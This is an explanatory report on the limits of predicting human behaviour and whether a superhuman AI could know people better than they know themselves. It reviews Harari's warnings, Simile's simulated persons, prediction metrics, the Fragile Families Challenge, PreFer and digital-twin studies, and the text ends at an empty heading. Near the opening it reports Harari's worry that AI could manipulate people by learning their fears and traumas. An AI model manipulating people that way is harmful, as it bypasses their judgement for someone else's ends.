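# Whether a smarter-than-human system can understand people better than they understand themselves, and the limits of predicting human behaviour

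## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Philosophers and social scientists have long argued about how predictable people are. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) traces the argument back at least to Cicero's *On Divination* of 44 BC. Artificial intelligence (AI) has extended it to whether a computer system far more capable than any human could forecast, explain and change what people do, and whether it could know a person better than that person does.

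The historian Yuval Noah Harari answered yes in *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full* (2020), his speech to the World Economic Forum. He offered a mock equation in which biological knowledge multiplied by computing power multiplied by data equals "the ability to hack humans". Whoever has enough of all three, he said, can know his politics, weaknesses and fears, and can "understand me better than I understand myself". Such a system could predict people's feelings and decisions, manipulate them, and eventually decide for them. In Nautilus' *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, he said it could sell a person anything, "whether a product or a politician". His example in 2020 was a biometric bracelet that reads blood pressure and heart rate. By 2026, according to LiFO's *Ο Γιουβάλ Νώε Χαράρι προειδοποιεί*, his worry had shifted to AIs that people treat as friends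 and that learn their traumas and weak points through conversation.

Most of the systems now in dispute are large language models. These are neural networks (programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers) that developers train on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, and then usually train further to follow instructions. In that text, people describe what they did, what they wanted and how others treated them, so a model that gets good at continuing it also picks up regularities in how people behave. One person's words also contain information about that person. The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind* describes research in which models such as ChatGPT and Claude judged people's personalities from short video diaries or recordings of whatever was on their minds.

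Michal Kosinski, a computational psychologist at Stanford, has been making a version of the claim for years, and a WIRED interview with him is titled "AI Will Understand Humans Better Than Humans Do". Parker reported in *Michal Kosinski* (2015) that he and his colleagues had found computers to be better judges of personality than people's friends. Later he gave early versions of OpenAI's GPT a test that psychologists use on small children, who see a sweet box with pencils inside and have to say how someone else will react on opening it. Gilson (2023) reported in *Are A.I. Text Generators Thinking Like Humans* that GPT-3.5 got 85% of such tasks right and GPT-4 nearly 90%. Kosinski concluded that the models had acquired something like theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and feel. Critics suspected that the models had memorised the answers from articles about the test,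 but Kosinski replied that he had written new versions to rule that out. Even if he is right, a model can pass this test by knowing how people in general react, without forecasting what any actual person will do. The 2015 study compared computers only with friends, so it leaves open whether they know a person better than that person does.

The boldest wording comes from Simile, a company building what it calls "a foundation model that predicts human behavior in any situation". Its founders include the Stanford researcher Joon Sung Park, now its chief executive. It came into public view in February 2026 with $100 million from investors, including Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. *Fei-Fei Li and Andrej Karpathy Back a New A.I. Use Case* (Observer, 2026) reports his reasoning that a language model has learned from vast numbers of people, so it could simulate a population instead of one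 "person". Simile's clients question simulated persons, which are language models given data about a real individual and asked to answer as that individual would. CVS Health used 400,000 of them to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. By July investors valued the company at $2 billion (Dina, 2026, *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers*), and its stated aim was to model all eight billion people on earth. Simile puts its accuracy at 85–99%.

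Sceptics think individual lives are largely unpredictable. Lundberg and colleagues describe a competition in which hundreds of researchers tried to predict American children's school grades at age 15 from data that ended at age nine. The best entry scored 0.19 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect. Stafford argues in *Predicting human behaviour* that language models reproduce what people have already done and written about, so their answers about anything new are merely plausible.

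### Four claims in one

These people are not all disagreeing about the same thing. The statement that a machine will know people better than they know themselves contains at least four claims:

- The system predicts people well.
- It predicts them better than they predict themselves.
- It understands them.
- It can steer them reliably.

Understanding, predicting and manipulating people are different things, though Harari treats each as if it followed from the one before. To see the difference, suppose a friend, Nadia, has been offered a job in another city and has a week to answer.

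Suppose a system reads Nadia's messages and gives a 90% probability that she will accept the offer. Over many such cases its probabilities are about right, so that about 90% of the people it gives a 90% probability do accept. The system predicts well, but Nadia predicts herself better, because she gave notice on her flat yesterday and no longer has any doubt. Suppose instead that she says she is certain to go, while the system gives 55% because it has data on many people who said the same and then stayed. If only about half of the people who say this leave, the system's forecasts will be more accurate than theirs, even though 55% is hardly better than a coin toss. A system can therefore outdo someone's self-prediction, her own forecast of what she will do, merely because she is bad at it.

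Understanding is different from both. The system may have found that people who leave an offer unanswered for four days nearly always refuse. On the fifth day it correctly predicts that Nadia will refuse, but nothing in it represents her reason, which is that her mother is ill and will not move. Her oldest friend knows this reason and also knows how badly she wants the job. He could explain either decision once she had made it, but the two considerations seem so evenly matched to him that he would not try to predict which she will make.

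Steering means changing what people do, by any means, towards an outcome the steerer has chosen. Manipulation is steering that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it. The system that predicts Nadia's refusal may be unable to change it, because she is refusing on account of her mother's illness, which no message can cure. A recruiter who has never met her, and could not predict what she would do otherwise, might change her mind by tripling the salary, because that would persuade most people.

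Steering also requires a forecast of what an action would change. Suppose 70% of candidates who visit the new city beforehand accept the job, against 30% of those who don't. An employer who pays for Nadia's trip should not expect to raise her chances from 30% to 70%, because most of the candidates who visited already wanted to move. For similar reasons, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, warns that prediction alone can be a poor way to work out what a hypothetical action would cause. Park makes much the same point from the seller's side in Latent Space's *Simulation*, saying that a client gains little from hearing that sales will collapse in two quarters and wants to know what to do now to prevent it.

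### What greater intelligence adds

In this report, a system is superhuman if it draws better conclusions than any human would from the same evidence. Such a system may have no more evidence than people do, and it is still subject to physical limits.

Prediction depends on data, computation and insight into which patterns in the data matter. Harari's formula is close to this, if his "biological knowledge" is widened to knowledge of people generally. Its weak point is that it multiplies these factors, so doubling the computing power doubles the result, however little data there is. In prediction, more computation adds nothing once a system has extracted everything its data contain.

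Existing records may reveal a good deal that human readers miss. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used essays by people born in Great Britain in 1958. The models predicted the writers' cognitive ability and education about as well as genetic data or expert assessment did, or better. The gain came from a better way of reading essays that already existed. A superhuman system might similarly infer that Nadia's mother is ill from train tickets and the hours at which Nadia answers messages, where a human reader would find nothing of interest.

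A smarter-than-human system could not infer an event that left no trace in its data. Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families in the grades study to find out why the forecasts had gone wrong. A girl they call Bella had a happy childhood, and the data used for her forecast ended when she was nine. Her father then died and her mother became depressed, which led Bella to struggle badly at school. Nothing in the earlier data could have revealed that death. Another girl, Lola, did better than forecast. When she was small, an elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning, and her grandparents provided an address that got her into a better school. The survey had not recorded this help, but a researcher could have asked about it.

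In Lola's case, intelligence does help with gathering data, since a cleverer investigator asks better questions. Simile is training an automated interviewer to learn as much as possible about a person in as little time as possible, as Park explains in Sequoia Capital's *Simulating Humans at Scale*. But people still have to answer the questions. Although the company can use the leading language models, it recruits people, asks them for their life stories and runs experiments in which they receive the goods they choose to buy. Park's reason is that text from the web mostly records what people say, which often differs from what they do. Raicu's *Pride, Prejudice, and Predictions about People* gives a literary example of the same shortage of data. Jane Austen's Elizabeth Bennet is very intelligent, but Mr Darcy's first proposal astonishes her because she had little information about him, and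 some of it came from people with reason to dislike him. Harari's bracelet would provide much more data, but only through a government's power to make people wear it.

Park also reports that larger models have stopped getting better at simulating people, because developers train them to be right and people are often wrong. This reflects how firms train current models, so it is weak evidence about a superhuman system, which could work out both the correct answer and the mistake Nadia will make.

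### Scoring a prediction

Suppose 100 people have job offers and 90 accept. Someone who knows nothing about them and guesses "accept" every time is right 90 times. This score from a trivial method is the baseline, so 90% accuracy on these people is no evidence that a system knows anything about them. If only half had accepted, 70% would be a respectable score. High baselines are common. Domingue, Rahal and colleagues (2025), in *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, draw on the same family study that supplied the grades. Only 6% of the families in its training data had gone through an eviction, so guessing "no eviction" for every family is right about 94% of the time.

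A system can also have real knowledge that its accuracy doesn't show. It might name ten of the 100 people as likely to refuse, of whom five do, and miss the other five refusers. That makes ten mistakes, so its accuracy is 90%, the same as for the blanket guess. But half of the people it named refused, compared with one in ten overall, so an employer would find the list worth paying for. Domingue and colleagues propose a measure that always compares two sets of forecasts. It is the amount that someone with the better set could expect to win, per dollar staked, from an opponent who had only the baseline.

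Simile's 85–99% therefore means little without knowing what a trivial guess would score on the same questions. The 85% in Park's published research is a different measure. It is prediction accuracy divided by the rate at which people gave the same answers again about two weeks later (their retest agreement). If people repeat their answers on 80 questions out of 100, a score of 85% means that 68 of the 100 predictions were correct.

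For quantities such as grades or years in a job, researchers often use the correlation across people, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely differences between the forecasts follow differences between the outcomes. Suppose four people stay in their new jobs for 1, 2, 3 and 4 years. Forecasts of 2, 1, 4 and 3 years have a correlation of 0.6 with what happened. Forecasts of 11, 12, 13 and 14 years have a perfect correlation of 1, although each is ten years too high. A forecast of 2.5 years for everybody matches the group's average exactly but does not distinguish between any two people. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, describes a similar result for the families, with forecasts that clustered near the average and failed to distinguish individuals. The best score for grades, 0.19, is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.44 if the forecasts are on the right scale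 (0.44 squared is 0.19).

A probabilistic prediction gives each possible action a probability. The first test is calibration, which means that events a forecaster puts at 70% should happen 70% of the time. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. If 90 of the 100 people with job offers accept, a forecaster who says 90% for everyone is perfectly calibrated but can't tell one person from another. Another forecaster says 98% for 50 of them, of whom 49 accept, and 82% for the rest, of whom 41 accept. She is just as well calibrated, and she has also found out something about who is likely to refuse.

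A single decision provides very little evidence on any of these measures. If the system gives Nadia a 70% chance of accepting and she refuses, the forecast may still have been a good one, because about three in ten such forecasts should end in a refusal. To find out whether a system predicts people better than they predict themselves, a researcher needs many decisions, and must record both the system's forecast and the person's own before each one.

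## Probabilistic prediction and its ceiling

A forecaster that makes the best possible use of its data can still be wrong about people. If a system has identical records for 1,000 people with job offers, and 700 of them will accept, it can do no better than give each person a 70% chance of accepting. If it has to answer yes or no, it should answer yes every time, and it will be wrong about 300 people. The best possible score, here 70% accuracy, is the ceiling, and the error that remains, here 30%, is the irreducible error. Both depend on the records as well as on the people. If the system also learns which of the 1,000 have given notice on their flats, it can split them into two groups whose members behave more alike, and the ceiling rises.

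### Three sources of error

Most forecasters also fall short of the ceiling. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) therefore divide a forecaster's error into two parts in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, the working-paper version of their study of 40 families. Learning error is the gap between the forecast and the true average outcome for people with the same records. Irreducible error is how much those people's outcomes vary around that average.

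For a yes/no outcome the arithmetic is short, and *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons* (2026) contains a full derivation. Let p be the true share of such people who say yes and f the forecast, and count each outcome as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The forecaster's miss is then (outcome − p) + (p − f). Squaring it gives two squares and a cross term, and the cross term averages zero because the outcomes average p. This leaves:

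average squared error = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

If 70% of people like Nadia accept and the system predicts a 60% chance, its average squared error is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. Perfect learning would remove only the 0.01, which comes from predicting 60% instead of 70%.

Irreducible error comes partly from facts that somebody could have measured but didn't, and partly from later events that no measurement at the time could have predicted. For example, if Bella's father died of a disease that a doctor could have detected when she was nine, the disease was an unmeasured fact, but if he died because a car hit him, nobody could probably have predicted it then.

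Intelligence alone reduces only learning error. A system that works out from train tickets that Nadia's mother is ill has reduced its learning error, because the information was already in its records. Finding out unmeasured facts requires more questions, more precise ones, new sensors, or access to records that someone else holds. The only remedy for unsettled events is to forecast later, when more has happened.

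Collecting more facts can also make learning harder. The families study recorded 12,942 variables about each child. Even with only two values per variable, there would be 2^12,942 possible combinations, and the researchers had 2,121 children to learn from. Cutting the list to 1,000 variables and considering them only singly and in pairs still leaves 500,500 quantities to estimate. Someone who already knew which few facts matter would need far fewer children, but Lundberg and colleagues saw no evidence that anyone knows this and were unsure whether anyone ever would. A superhuman system might learn some of it from other sources, such as everything people have written about growing up. It could then learn more from the data on the same 2,121 children than any human team.

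### What repeated answers reveal about the ceiling

Measuring irreducible error directly would require many people with identical records, but no two people match on thousands of variables. For survey answers, researchers can instead ask the same person the same question twice.

If someone says yes with probability p each time he is asked, and his first answer does not influence his second, he says yes twice with probability p² and no twice with probability (1 − p)². His retest agreement is therefore p² + (1 − p)². The best guess is his more likely answer, which is right with probability max(p, 1 − p). For p = 0.8, he agrees with himself 64% + 4% = 68% of the time, but someone who always guesses yes is right 80% of the time. The guesser does better because a constant guess fails only when the answer being predicted is the less likely one, whereas his two answers differ whenever exactly one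 of them is.

So prediction accuracy can exceed retest agreement. In a real survey, p varies between people and questions, and the researcher usually knows only the average agreement, R. The best possible accuracy then lies between R and (1 + √(2R − 1))/2, or between 80% and 89% when R = 80%.

Accuracy is at the bottom of this range if 60% of the answers never change and the other 40% are coin tosses. Half of the coin tosses match on the retest, so agreement is 60% + 20% = 80%. A predictor also gets half of them right, so its accuracy is 80% too. Accuracy is at the top if every answer is equally unsteady, with an 89% chance of the usual one. If someone gives their usual answer with probability a, agreement is R = 1 − 2a(1 − a), so a = (1 + √(2R − 1))/2. Nothing does better than uniform answers because a rises more slowly as R increases, so a mixture of steady and unsteady answers with the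 same overall R always has lower average accuracy.

Squared error gives an exact limit instead of a range. If a person answers yes to a yes/no question with probability p, they change their answer when asked again with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the irreducible error p(1 − p). If people change 20% of their answers, the lowest possible average squared error is therefore 0.10, even if some people change their answers more often than others.

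Scores such as Park's, which divide accuracy by retest agreement, can therefore exceed 100%. Always guessing yes about the man with p = 0.8 would score 80/68, or about 118%.

The derivation assumes that the two occasions are independent and that the person has not changed in between. Memory violates the first assumption. If people answer a yes-or-no question at random and two weeks later repeat what they remember saying, retest agreement is 100%, though nobody could have predicted the first answers correctly more than half the time. A real change in the person lowers retest agreement, as when a woman says in March that she is looking for work and in May that she isn't. A system that knew she had found a job in April could still get both answers right, so accuracy can exceed the supposed upper limit.

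A person's answers can also change with mood. Someone might say yes when rested and no when tired, and be rested four days out of five. A predictor using only their past answers would give yes a probability of 0.8, but one that also had data on how they had slept could be right every time. Retest agreement therefore limits a predictor that has full information about a person's lasting traits but none about their state on the day.

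### One buyer and ten thousand

Forecasts of groups can be very accurate even when the ceiling on accuracy for individuals is low. If 10,000 people each buy a product with probability 0.3, independently of one another, the best guess about any one of them is that he won't buy, and it will be wrong 30% of the time. Expected sales are 3,000, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 46. In 95% of cases the total will fall between roughly 2,910 and 3,090, so the seller knows how much stock to order without knowing who will buy. Yes/no guesses couldn't produce this forecast, because 10,000 guesses of "no" add up to zero sales.

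*Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) describes a real case of this kind. An earlier team had built a model of how widely posts spread on Twitter. On average, its predictions matched the actual spread almost perfectly, scoring about 0.98 on the scale used for the grade forecasts, but for individual posts they scored about 0.34.

The seller's calculation depends on the buyers deciding independently. If a rumour is equally likely to raise everybody's probability to 0.4 or lower it to 0.2, expected sales are still 3,000, but actual sales will be close to 2,000 or close to 4,000. Adding more customers doesn't make the percentage error smaller. Imitation can have a similar effect even without a rumour.

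*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) demonstrated this with an experiment known as Music Lab. Its 14,341 participants, recruited mostly through a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. Everyone else also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly assigned these people to eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero, so that in effect the same market ran eight times.

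In all eight worlds, the popular songs took a larger share of the downloads than they did among people who chose independently. A song's share also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. The researchers first scattered the songs at random over a grid, then repeated the experiment with the songs listed in order of popularity, which made other people's choices more conspicuous. The songs' success became more unequal and less predictable. Quality, which they measured by a song's popularity in the independent group, still mattered. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

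Salganik and colleagues concluded that no amount of knowledge about the songs or the participants could remove this unpredictability. Their conclusion is convincing for forecasts based on general facts about the audience, because the eight worlds drew on the same population. It is less clear that it holds for a system that knew every visitor's taste and order of arrival, although hardly anyone could collect such data.

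Forecasting also becomes much easier after the first few hundred downloads. Martin and colleagues call waiting for such early data "peeking" and exclude it because it doesn't help someone decide what to produce. They forecast how posts would spread on Twitter using only information available before each post went out. Their best model explained less than half of the variation, even with data on how well identical content had done before. In their simulation of a similar network, a predictor with perfect knowledge of the network and of each post's appeal could do far better, but a small error in estimating appeal substantially lowered the limit on accuracy. A superhuman system would face the same limit unless it could measure appeal almost perfectly.

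### The Fragile Families Challenge

Researchers can't rerun a person's life to see how much its outcome varies, so they have looked for a lower bound on its predictability by testing how well the best available forecasters do. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known attempt, the Fragile Families Challenge, which included a competition to predict children's grades.

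The data covered 4,242 families who had a child in a large American city around the year 2000. Interviewers had spoken to mothers, fathers, teachers and eventually the children, and had tested the children at home. From the data up to age nine, 160 teams predicted six outcomes at age 15:

- the child's grades;
- the child's grit, or perseverance;
- whether the family had suffered an eviction;
- how much material hardship it had experienced;
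- whether the child's main caregiver had lost a job;
- whether that caregiver had taken part in job training.

The teams could see the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers judged the final predictions on families whose outcomes no team had seen.

The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The organisers also had an expert choose four variables for a simple model: the mother's ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. This model did only slightly worse than the best entries and beat many of the others. Although the teams used very different methods, their predictions were closer to one another than to the true outcomes. Nearly every team made poor predictions for the same families, especially those with unusual results, such as very high or very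 low grades.

One group's incompetence cannot explain the low scores of 160 teams. But all of them could have scored well below the ceiling, because they learned from the same small set of families and may have missed the same patterns.

For the follow-up by Lundberg and colleagues, sixteen researchers conducted 114 interviews with 73 people from the 40 families. They chose many children whose grades were far better or far worse than the best model predicted, and some whose grades it predicted well. To avoid leading questions, the main interviewer did not know how the child had done.

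Besides Bella and Lola, they met Charles, who attended an online school. He usually worked upstairs, where his parents could see him. In the term the study measured, he worked in the basement and played video games. His grade average that term was 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, while the forecast was 3.15. His mother then stopped him from working in the basement, and he reported getting As in the years after ninth grade.

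Hennessey's average was 1.25, against a forecast of 2.71. At nine she had described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the worst answer available. In the interview she talked about physical fights and being put out of the house. A more detailed question could have separated her from children who gave the same answer for milder reasons, but no question at age nine could have revealed which room Charles would work in years later.

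The interviews did not produce a short list of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. A wealthy family from another state mentored one boy, and another boy's landlord built him a gym. These explanations are plausible, but they come from people looking back on their own lives. Many children have a kind landlord or a games console in the basement, and the study does not show how their grades usually turn out. It therefore identifies likely causes of irreducible error without measuring how much error each produces.

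The irreducible error in the study is relative to one set of variables and a gap of six years, so *The Unpredictability of Life* (Nautilus, 2024) overstated the result by reporting it as "a fundamental limit on our ability to foretell the complexities of life". In the same article, Lundberg concludes more modestly that people should not assume growing computing power will make every outcome predictable.

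### Proposed limits and a reply

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, and Matthew Salganik, a sociologist who helped to run both Music Lab and the Challenge, have taught a course at Princeton on whether enough data and computing power would make everything predictable. In *Limits to prediction* (2020), an essay for their students, they warned that they did not agree with each other on every point. One of their hypotheses, as Raicu quotes it, was that "shocks" upend lives. Their examples include a lottery jackpot, an accident, and a narrowly won college place.

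By the time of Salganik and Narayanan (2024), in *Limits to prediction*, the revised essay, they had a list of six mechanisms that they did not expect better data, algorithms or hardware to overcome fully:

- Tiny differences can grow until they decide the outcome, as they do in the weather.
- Success leads to more success, and failure to more failure. An eviction can cost someone a job, and losing the job can lead to drug abuse.
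- People act strategically. If a war is foreseeable, one side has a reason to take steps to avoid it.
- Important facts go unrecorded. Some landlords evict tenants much more readily than others, but a survey of tenants contains nothing about that.
- Even eight billion people may be too few to learn from if the patterns are complex enough.
- Patterns change. Covid-19 altered how people respond to epidemics, so older models of influenza may need adjusting.

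Greater intelligence would help with some of these more than others. A superhuman system would need fewer examples and should notice sooner when a pattern has changed. It would still lack the unrecorded facts, and it would need them in much finer detail where small differences grow. The list is not evidence about what better algorithms could achieve, because the two authors assumed from the outset that algorithms were not a serious limitation. They had also hoped to quantify irreducible error, but by 2024 they acknowledged that they had failed.

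Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, think such a number cannot be found. They argue that an outcome is unpredictable only relative to some body of information, and that nobody can tell when all the avoidable error has been removed. Avoidable error, on their account, comes from an imperfect model, poorly measured inputs or a poorly measured outcome. The Challenge may have had all three problems. For instance, the children reported their own grades, so a forecast could count as wrong because a child had misremembered. Yan and Rahal add that data nobody could collect until recently, such as chemical changes that affect how genes work, are becoming available. In their view, life trajectories "may be trivial to predict in the future".

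They are right that a low score does not prove a low ceiling, but nobody knows whether the missing facts would improve predictions much, so their argument is no reason to expect a high ceiling either. It also applies less well where researchers can repeat the process they are studying. Retests and Music Lab both let researchers estimate the ceiling for a stated kind of information, which is often what a forecaster needs to know.

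### Newer attempts on life outcomes

The Challenge's organisers may have happened to choose six unpredictable outcomes, which could explain its low scores. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, tested this on the same study by predicting 484 outcomes at age 15, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median score was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the model they selected did no better than guessing the average. Some outcomes were more predictable, including whether the child's biological parents were married to each other (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53).

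Complex models had a median advantage of only 0.01 over a model with a single variable. The advantage was larger for height, but it nearly disappeared when the researchers gave the simple model a second variable, the child's height relative to other children at age nine. Outcomes that combine several answers, such as a hardship scale based on 11 questions, were somewhat more predictable than the rest (a median of 0.06 against 0.02). This would be expected if chance variations partly cancel out, as they do among the 10,000 buyers. The study used standard methods on about 2,100 families, and Cantrell and colleagues leave open how newer models already trained on many other tables of data would perform.

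A more encouraging result came from Denmark, whose government keeps detailed records on about six million people. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) turned each person's diagnoses, jobs, income and addresses into a dated sequence of events, written in an artificial language. These sequences were used to train life2vec, a transformer, which is the kind of neural network that underlies large language models. Using records from 2008 to 2015, life2vec predicted which people aged 30 to 55 would die within the next four years. It scored 0.41 on a measure of agreement between predictions and outcomes where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was 11% better than the alternatives, which included the life tables that insurers use and simpler neural networks.

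Savcisens and colleagues contrasted this with the Challenge and concluded that accurate predictions about individuals are possible with sufficiently detailed data. The comparison is weak. Medical records bear directly on who will die, and life2vec did better on people with more medical events in their records. Death also depends much less on a person's choices than school grades do. In predicting people's answers to four personality questions, life2vec clearly beat a simpler neural network on only two.

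A Dutch competition called PreFer tested life2vec and competing methods on the same task. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the following three years. Some used a survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people, and a smaller group also had government registers covering nearly six million.

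The organisers used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model identifies most of the people who have a child and rarely predicts a child for someone who doesn't. The best model for the registers, which used an established method that combines many decision trees, scored 0.59. It identified 64% of the people who had a child, but only 55% of those it predicted would have a child did. A version of life2vec scored 0.57, as did a language model that one team had trained further on life histories written as ordinary text.

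The best survey model scored 0.76 after training on only 987 people. Births were more common in the survey sample, which inflates that score, but the survey model also had a smaller squared error than the model that used a quarter of a century of official records when the researchers tested both on the same people. Its advantage came largely from a question about whether and when people intended to have a child. A model that used this answer alone scored 0.64, and most of the survey entries failed to beat it. Two of the strongest models became much worse when the researchers removed the question, so the rest of the survey could not make up for it.

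Larger samples would probably not have improved the predictions much, since the register model gained little after about 100,000 people and the survey model gained little after about 1,000. More facts did help, as adding the register model's forecasts to the survey model raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68 among people for whom both were available. The top five register models all failed to identify the same 21% of the people who had a child, which suggests that the data contained few clues about them. But the teams built these models in 2024, and a much more capable system might find clues that all five missed.

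PreFer also produced an estimate of the ceiling, which the Challenge lacked. Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which everyone knows whether they want a child within three years and never changes their mind. Couples who want one start trying at once, and chance determines when they conceive and whether the pregnancy lasts. A few of the other couples have a child because their contraception fails. They then fitted a model using each person's age, wishes and partnership status, so that its only errors came from chance. Depending on how many births they attributed to failed contraception, the model scored 0.86 to 0.94 for a population like the survey's and 0.88 to 0.96 for one like the registers'.

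The simulation treats as chance some biology that doctors might one day measure, and measuring it would raise the ceiling. But real couples also separate, lose jobs and change their minds, which probably lowers the ceiling by more. The best survey model fell at least 0.10 short of the simulated ceiling. A superhuman system could close part of that gap, but nobody knows how much of the gap comes from decisions the couples had not yet made at the end of 2020.

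## How well present systems predict individuals and groups

Forecasters in the Fragile Families Challenge and PreFer had to predict events years ahead, many of which were not yet determined. Predicting how a person will answer a question today should be easier. Companies such as Simile sell largely this kind of prediction, and several research groups have tested how well leading language models can do it.

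### A thousand simulated Americans

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built simulations of 1,052 American adults. They first used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then repeated the work with Anthropic's much newer Claude Opus 5.5 for a revised version in November 2026. Three of the researchers, including Park, founded the company Simile after collecting the data, and a fourth owns part of it. They therefore have an interest in good results, though they also report several bad ones.

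In the summer of 2024, each participant talked for about two hours with an automated voice interviewer, which asked for their life story and their views on work, money, health and politics. Participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances. They also filled in a personality questionnaire and played five games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

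The researchers gave the model different amounts of this material about each person and told it to answer as that person would. They withheld the question it was answering, and they dropped 27 GSS questions that closely resembled something in the interview. For comparison, they trained two other systems on the other participants' answers to the same questions. One was a conventional classifier that combines many small decision trees. The other was Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small language model that anyone can download. On the remaining 150 questions the scores were:

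| Source of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Opus 5.5 with a short self-description | 59.7% |
| Opus 5.5 with demographics | 60.4% |
| Opus 5.5 with the person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4% |
| Classifier with demographics and other survey answers | 72.6% |
| Opus 5.5 with interview and survey | 72.8% |
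| Trained Qwen model with interview and survey | 75.2% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

Given each person's age, sex, race, party and ideology, Opus scored about one percentage point higher than a method that gave everybody the most common answer. That comparison slightly understates Opus's advantage, because Opus had not seen how the sample answered. Someone relying on the public 2022 General Social Survey would have scored 56.3% on the 132 questions available for comparison, against 58.6% for Opus with demographics. The interview and survey together added 12 points, a real gain in knowledge about individuals.

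"Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People" (Park et al.) reported a score of 85% for predicting individuals' survey answers. This score is the model's accuracy divided by the rate at which people gave the same answers when retested. Opus, given the interview and survey, now scores 92% on that measure, but predicting the most common answer for everybody scores 75%.

Much of the gain seems to come from careful reading. The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring it for about four more in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Deleting a random 80% of each interview lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Accuracy was 68.7% when bullet-point summaries replaced the transcripts, so how people spoke contributed very little. Interviews were most useful for predicting facts about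 people's lives, and survey answers for predicting their attitudes.

For 200 participants, the researchers also asked Opus for the probability of each possible answer. These probabilities were well calibrated both with demographics alone and with the full material, but they were far more informative with the full material. Compared with forecasting the sample's overall split of answers for every participant, the full material cut the squared error by 28%, and demographics alone cut it by 3%.

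Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.86 between simulated and real scores on five personality traits, against 0.95 when participants retook the test. They calculated it within each person, across the five traits, so a model can score higher by predicting that everyone is more agreeable than neurotic, which is how most people describe themselves. Opus scored 0.73 with demographics alone, although its average error was then no smaller than if it had given everyone the average score. When the researchers instead compared people with one another on traits such as extraversion and neuroticism, the correlation was 0.56 for the model given interviews, against 0.86 on the retest.

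The sample was also somewhat easy to predict. Another 415 people completed the interview but didn't return for the second round. Opus correctly predicted 68.3% of their answers, four percentage points less than for those who came back.

### Questions on new subjects

*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a language model could predict people's answers to new questions, which is closer to what companies usually want from simulated customers. It used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which more than 2,000 Americans had answered over 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and many other topics. GPT-4.1 used this data to answer as each person in 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, luxury goods and hiring. The studies measured 164 outcomes, including how willing people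 were to share an article or apply for a job. According to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors' of the people*, which reports on the version published in *Science Advances*, 1,784 people took part.

The simulated persons were about 75% accurate, but this can't be compared directly with the lower GSS figure, because Peng and colleagues gave credit for near misses. They divided the average miss by the length of the answer scale and subtracted the result from one. If people's answers are spread evenly along a slider from 0 to 100, always guessing 50 will miss by 25 on average and score 75%, while random guesses will miss by 33 and score 67%. In the studies, random answers scored 63%, and simulated persons based only on demographics did about as well as those based on 500 answers.

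The correlation across people, a more revealing measure, averaged 0.20, so on a typical outcome the simulated answers accounted for only about 4% of the differences between people (0.2 squared is 0.04). It was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, so the simulations did capture some differences between individuals, and the 500 answers helped. In one of the study's sharpest contrasts, on a question about feeling a lack of control, they raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56 while accuracy rose only from 89% to 91%. According to the published abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, the simulated persons were "only modestly more accurate" than the same language model without any information about the individual.

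These results look much worse than Park's, and the scoring explains only part of the difference. On a broadly similar measure, Park's simulated persons had a correlation of 0.64 with the real ones on GSS questions with graded answers, probably because GSS questions resemble one another. Someone's view on abortion after rape, for example, is a strong clue to their view on abortion in other cases. In a check on 100 people with GPT-4o and survey answers alone, accuracy fell from 64.3% when the researchers withheld only the question being predicted to 60.2% when they withheld the whole block of related questions. Opus 5.5 might also have done better than GPT-4.1 on Peng's studies, but those studies are the more relevant test for predicting reactions to something new.

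### Money and promises

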